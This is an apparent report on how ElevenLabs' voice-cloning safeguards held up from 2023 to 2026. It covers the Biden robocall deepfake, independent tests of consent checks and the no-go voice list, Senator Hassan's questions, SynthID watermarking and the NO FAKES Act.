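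Many actors, including Mike Pollock, who plays Doctor Eggman in the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, also wanted a law giving them a right to their vocal likeness. Pollock told Gizmodo that he had spent more than a year asking websites and YouTube users to take down imitations of his characters. Existing American law offered only partial help. A lawyer quoted by Shrivastava pointed to copyright in the recordings and to "rights of publicity", which can restrict the commercial use of a celebrity's voice. But actors had often signed the recordings over to producers, and trolls who post clips for fun aren't using the voices commercially.

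A new right would be most useful against an identifiable company. It would have done little to stop the anonymous people who doxed Veffer, but it could have strengthened the position of Allegra Clark, who voices Beidou, a ship captain in *Genshin Impact*. Shrivastava reported in October 2023 that Clark had found a TikTok video that put Beidou in a sexually suggestive scene. The character spoke lines Clark had never recorded, in a voice that sounded exactly like hers. Clark took it as a joke, but feared her client would think she had taken part, which could have breached her contract.

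Shrivastava wrote that the video's creator had used ElevenLabs. When Clark asked the company to remove the audio and prevent anyone from cloning her voice again, it replied that it hadn't determined that its technology had made the clip. That reply seems inconsistent with its February statement that it could identify everything made with its software, although it may not have searched its records for her. The company also told her it would act immediately only if the clip was "hate speech or defamatory", and it never followed up.

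By contrast, Uberduck had removed a clone of the actor Cissy Jones's voice after she complained. Doing the same would have been harder for ElevenLabs because its users uploaded their own samples, so it would have needed to recognise new copies of Clark's voice. But Clark and ElevenLabs disagreed mainly about when anyone needed her permission. Staniszewski told Shrivastava that users needed the explicit consent of the person they cloned if the result could be "damaging or libelous". Clark thought they needed it whatever the clip contained, because it was "very violating to hear yourself speak when it isn't really you".

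## How the safeguards held up, 2024 to 2026

### The Biden robocall

The first big public test of the 2023 measures came a year after the 4chan clips. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of residents received a robocall in which a voice like Joe Biden's told Democrats not to vote until November.

*Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) described how hard it was to identify the software behind the fake Biden recording. The Bloomberg reporters got a copy from the state attorney general's office and uploaded it to ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier, which returned a 2% likelihood that the audio came from the company's software. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed background noise and silence, cut the audio into 155 segments of a quarter of a second each, and compared them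 with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. It concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly made the recording. When the reporters ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the classifier, it returned an 84% match.

At launch, ElevenLabs had claimed that its classifier was over 90% accurate even on audio that had passed through a codec, but a phone line evidently degraded the audio more. A moderator in the company's support channel indicated that the classifier needed the raw file, which nobody investigating the call had. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, also tried the classifier on a copy and concluded that the call was probably made with ElevenLabs, so the result may have depended on which recording each person had.

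This was a bad failure because the classifier is best suited to users like a reporter checking one suspicious clip. Without Pindrop's help, the Bloomberg team might have ruled ElevenLabs out. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, repeated the test in mid-March with the attorney general's copy and again got 2%, labelled "very unlikely". Of the four free detectors Tuquero tried, only one, from Lyu's laboratory, flagged the call as probably synthetic.

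Tracing worked better, but only after voters had heard the message. An unnamed person told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs, after learning of Pindrop's findings, traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. It was unclear whether the company had given the user's payment details to investigators.

Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, came forward in February as the maker of the audio. He told NBC News that it had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. A political consultant paid him $150 for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. Carpenter said he hadn't known how his client would distribute the recording.

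His account suggests two weaknesses in the 2023 paywall. A dollar was trivial for a man with a paying client. The payment details also belonged to him, as the clip's maker, and would not by themselves have led anyone to the consultant who ordered it.

ElevenLabs also had few people to look for misuse. Staniszewski said in January 2024 that five of its 40 employees handled content moderation. The company reported that users had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If each moderator worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing but listen, together they could have heard about 1% of it. They needed software or outsiders to identify suspect audio, and in this case an outside company identified it.

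### The no-go voices

Until then, ElevenLabs had let users clone the voices of politicians and other public figures if listeners could clearly tell that the clip was a parody, which the company could judge only after the clip was made.

In February 2024 ElevenLabs added a list of "no-go voices", which at first covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nover reported in *Hello?* that the company planned to extend it to other languages and elections. The system screens the uploaded sample and is supposed to block cloning if the voice is on the list. Unlike the paywall, this could stop a paying customer from cloning Biden's voice. It would also block satirical clones of his voice, which the old policy had allowed.

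An independent test followed in May. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested whether six popular tools would produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians. Each tool was tested 40 times, with five statements for each politician. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 tests that used the voices of Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. Global News attributed these blocks to the no-go list. But ElevenLabs produced convincing clips in 14 of the 15 tests with the European politicians Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. The other five tools produced convincing clips in 179 of their 200 tests.

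The researchers used only one video of each politician, so the 25 blocks amount to only five recognised voices out of eight. Those five were roughly the voices that ElevenLabs had said it would block. The test gives little idea of how well the system would recognise the same people in other recordings.

Three of the rival tools required the user to supply a recording of a specific statement, a check similar to ElevenLabs' own. The researchers still got convincing clips from them in 99 of 120 tests, which supports Staniszewski's 2023 warning that people could tamper with such checks. A list of blocked voices worked much better for very famous people, but it doesn't protect someone like Abbey Veffer, the voice actor whom harassers doxed in 2023, unless the company has a reason to add her.

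### The Consumer Reports test

*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a March 2025 report by the American consumer group Consumer Reports, covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a voice from existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

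Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly accessible audio with four of the six products, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four had no technical mechanism to check that the speaker had agreed. They asked only for self-attestation, such as a ticked box confirming the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had technical checks, but the researchers found that users could get past them. The ElevenLabs clone cost $5, according to NBC Miami.

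Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study's sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied. These limitations matter little for the main finding, since one successful clone is enough to show that a product lets people proceed without a consent check. The study couldn't show how often people abuse these products. It also didn't test the no-go list, because an ordinary employee's voice would not be on it.

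### Which clones need verification

By 2025, ElevenLabs had been checking voices used in Professional Voice Cloning for more than a year. Consumer Reports almost certainly used Instant Voice Cloning, which is quicker and comes with the cheapest paid plan.

ElevenLabs' descriptions conflict on whether instant voice cloning includes verification. Its late-2026 *Safety* page mentions "technological verification" only for professional clones. In its *Instant Voice Cloning* guide, users upload or record audio, confirm "that you have the right and consent to clone the voice", and save. But *Voice cloning*, part of the company's technical documentation, says that both instant and professional cloning include a voice verification step.

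The step-by-step guide is probably the better evidence of what a customer encounters. Fora Soft, a software developer that reviewed the service in November 2026, also said instant cloning required only a ticked box. ElevenLabs may check some instant clones and not others. But if the guide is complete, someone with a minute of a stranger's speech can still clone the voice by subscribing and making a false promise, as in 2023.

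The rules for professional clones have become stricter. According to ElevenLabs' help-centre page *Voice Cloning*, customers may make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned. Fora Soft explained that the other person has to create the clone on their own account and can then share it. This gives actors somewhat more control than reading a prompt for a producer's account, because the clone stays in the actor's account. ElevenLabs concedes that its check can establish that the requester was present and taking part, but cannot guarantee that the uploaded recording belongs to them.

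### Senator Hassan's questions

On 16 April 2026 Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video-editing company Veed. Her letter to Staniszewski, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited the Consumer Reports study and the robocall, for which the Federal Communications Commission had fined the consultant $6 million. Her main concern was fraud, and she described a man who stole about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. Victims said the calls imitated their relatives' voices. She did not say that he had used ElevenLabs, and Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing.

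Hassan asked how ElevenLabs verifies that a speaker has consented, whether it requires audio recorded in real time, and if not, why not. She asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent the company had caught before the clone was created, and how many after. For the no-go voices, she asked how many attempts there had been, how many were blocked in real time, how many succeeded, and the estimated success rate. She also asked how many users the company had banned for scams and how it kept them from coming back.

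These are the right questions, but a blocking rate would need careful reading because a company can count only the attempts it notices. Suppose users make 1,000 attempts to clone forbidden voices. The system blocks 900, and staff later discover 50 of the 100 clones that got through. The company would calculate a success rate of 900 out of 950, or about 95%, when the true rate is 90%. The fewer of those clones staff find, the higher the calculated rate. Outside testers avoid this problem because they know how many attempts they have made.

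ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards to prevent misuse of our technology". The safeguards it mentioned included blocking clones of celebrities and public figures, and reviewing content with both software and people. The statement, as Axios reported it, contained none of the numbers Hassan had requested.

### The SynthID watermark

ElevenLabs said in January 2023, before the beta opened, that it was working on a watermark. It began adding one in June 2026, when it adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID (Sood, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, 26 June 2026).

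SynthID hides a pattern in the sound, which anyone can check for with ElevenLabs' free Audio Detector. In principle it is more robust than the AI Speech Classifier, which relies on traces that a voice model leaves in its output. A new model might leave different traces, but the company can still add the same kind of watermark. Fletcher wrote that the pattern survives compression, trimming and changes of speed, and that nobody can copy it onto audio made elsewhere. A copied watermark could make a genuine recording look fake. He claimed a high detection rate and few false positives but gave no figures, and he did not mention phone calls, on which the classifier had performed poorly in 2024.

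ElevenLabs first watermarked text-to-speech audio made by free users. According to its price list, free users cannot clone voices, so the first watermarks went on speech in pre-made or designed voices and not on the clones most likely to deceive people. ElevenLabs said in *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* that it would extend the watermark to all plans and audio products throughout July. Audio made before June 2026 does not carry this watermark, so its absence from an older clip does not show that the clip was made without ElevenLabs.

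Fora Soft reported that the European Union's AI Act required companies to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable way, and that companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The classifier is still available, free and without a login. ElevenLabs says the classifier analyses only the first minute of a sample and returns a probability. Its page for the classifier gives no separate accuracy figures for newer voice models, so a user can't tell whether a low score is equally reliable for all of them.

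### Election safeguards and current access

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), published in July and updated on 5 October, describes the company's precautions for that year's elections. The no-go list now aims to cover public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures". Automated systems also scan for hate speech, scams and other prohibited content, and can block some of it before the software generates audio.

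If both measures work as described, a user who tried to make the Emma Watson clip today would face two obstacles that did not exist in January 2023, one for her voice and one for the text. It is harder to tell how often they work, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its test before this expansion and ElevenLabs gave no blocking rates in its election post. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block honest users or miss malicious ones. The company also tolerates less political parody than it once did. Fora Soft reported that ElevenLabs now forbids impersonating candidates and officials even when a user claims to have permission.

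Cloning remains cheap. In November 2026 the $6 monthly plan covered only instant cloning. Professional cloning required the Creator plan, listed at $11 for the first month and $22 after that. There was also a $1 introductory offer, due to end on 1 December according to a banner on ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* page. Carpenter said the Biden audio had also cost him $1. An instant clone needs at least ten seconds of audio, although ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes.

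The paywall may not always have stayed in place. In April 2026, ElevenLabs' advertising page *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* offered instant cloning on the free plan with "no credit card required". The company's later price list includes no cloning on that plan, and Fora Soft found none when it re-checked the prices on 20 November. The advertisement may have been a mistake or a temporary offer. If it was accurate, the company had temporarily dropped the main restriction it introduced after the 4chan clips.

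### The NO FAKES Act

Voice actors were asking in 2023 for a legal right to their voices, and Congress has not yet passed one. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591 in the Senate, H.R. 8915 in the House) would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. According to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the NO FAKES Act to Regulate AI Replicas*, the bill would let people demand the removal of an unauthorised replica without going to court, with exceptions for news reporting, parody and criticism. This could help victims of anonymous harassers, because the demand would go to the website rather than the person who posted the clip. Fora Soft reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected that it needed stronger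 protection for satire and commentary. No House committee had marked up the House version by November, and supporters may have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

### The 2023 safeguards in late 2026

| Safeguard | Promised or proposed in 2023 | What exists now | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Only paying users can clone voices | Instant cloning from $6 a month; an April 2026 advertisement offered it free | Carpenter said the Biden audio cost $1; the clone Consumer Reports made cost $5 |
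| Tracing and bans | Trace any clip to a user and ban people who make harmful content | The company still claims it can trace clips, and bans persistent or serious violators | Reporters learned of one suspension after the robocall, from an unnamed source; outsiders cannot inspect the records |
| Consent verification | Users read out a text chosen by the company | Required for professional clones; the company's pages conflict on instant ones | Consumer Reports found only self-attestation at ElevenLabs; spoken checks at rival companies often failed |
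| Manual approval | Staff check every cloning request (proposed, not adopted) | Software screens samples against the no-go list | The Center for Countering Digital Hate found five of eight politicians' voices blocked in 2024 |
| AI Speech Classifier | A public tool to identify the company's audio | Free; analyses the first minute | 2% on the robocall recording, 84% on a cleaned copy |
| Watermark | In development in January 2023 | SynthID, introduced in phases from June 2026 | Fletcher cites only the company's own benchmarks |
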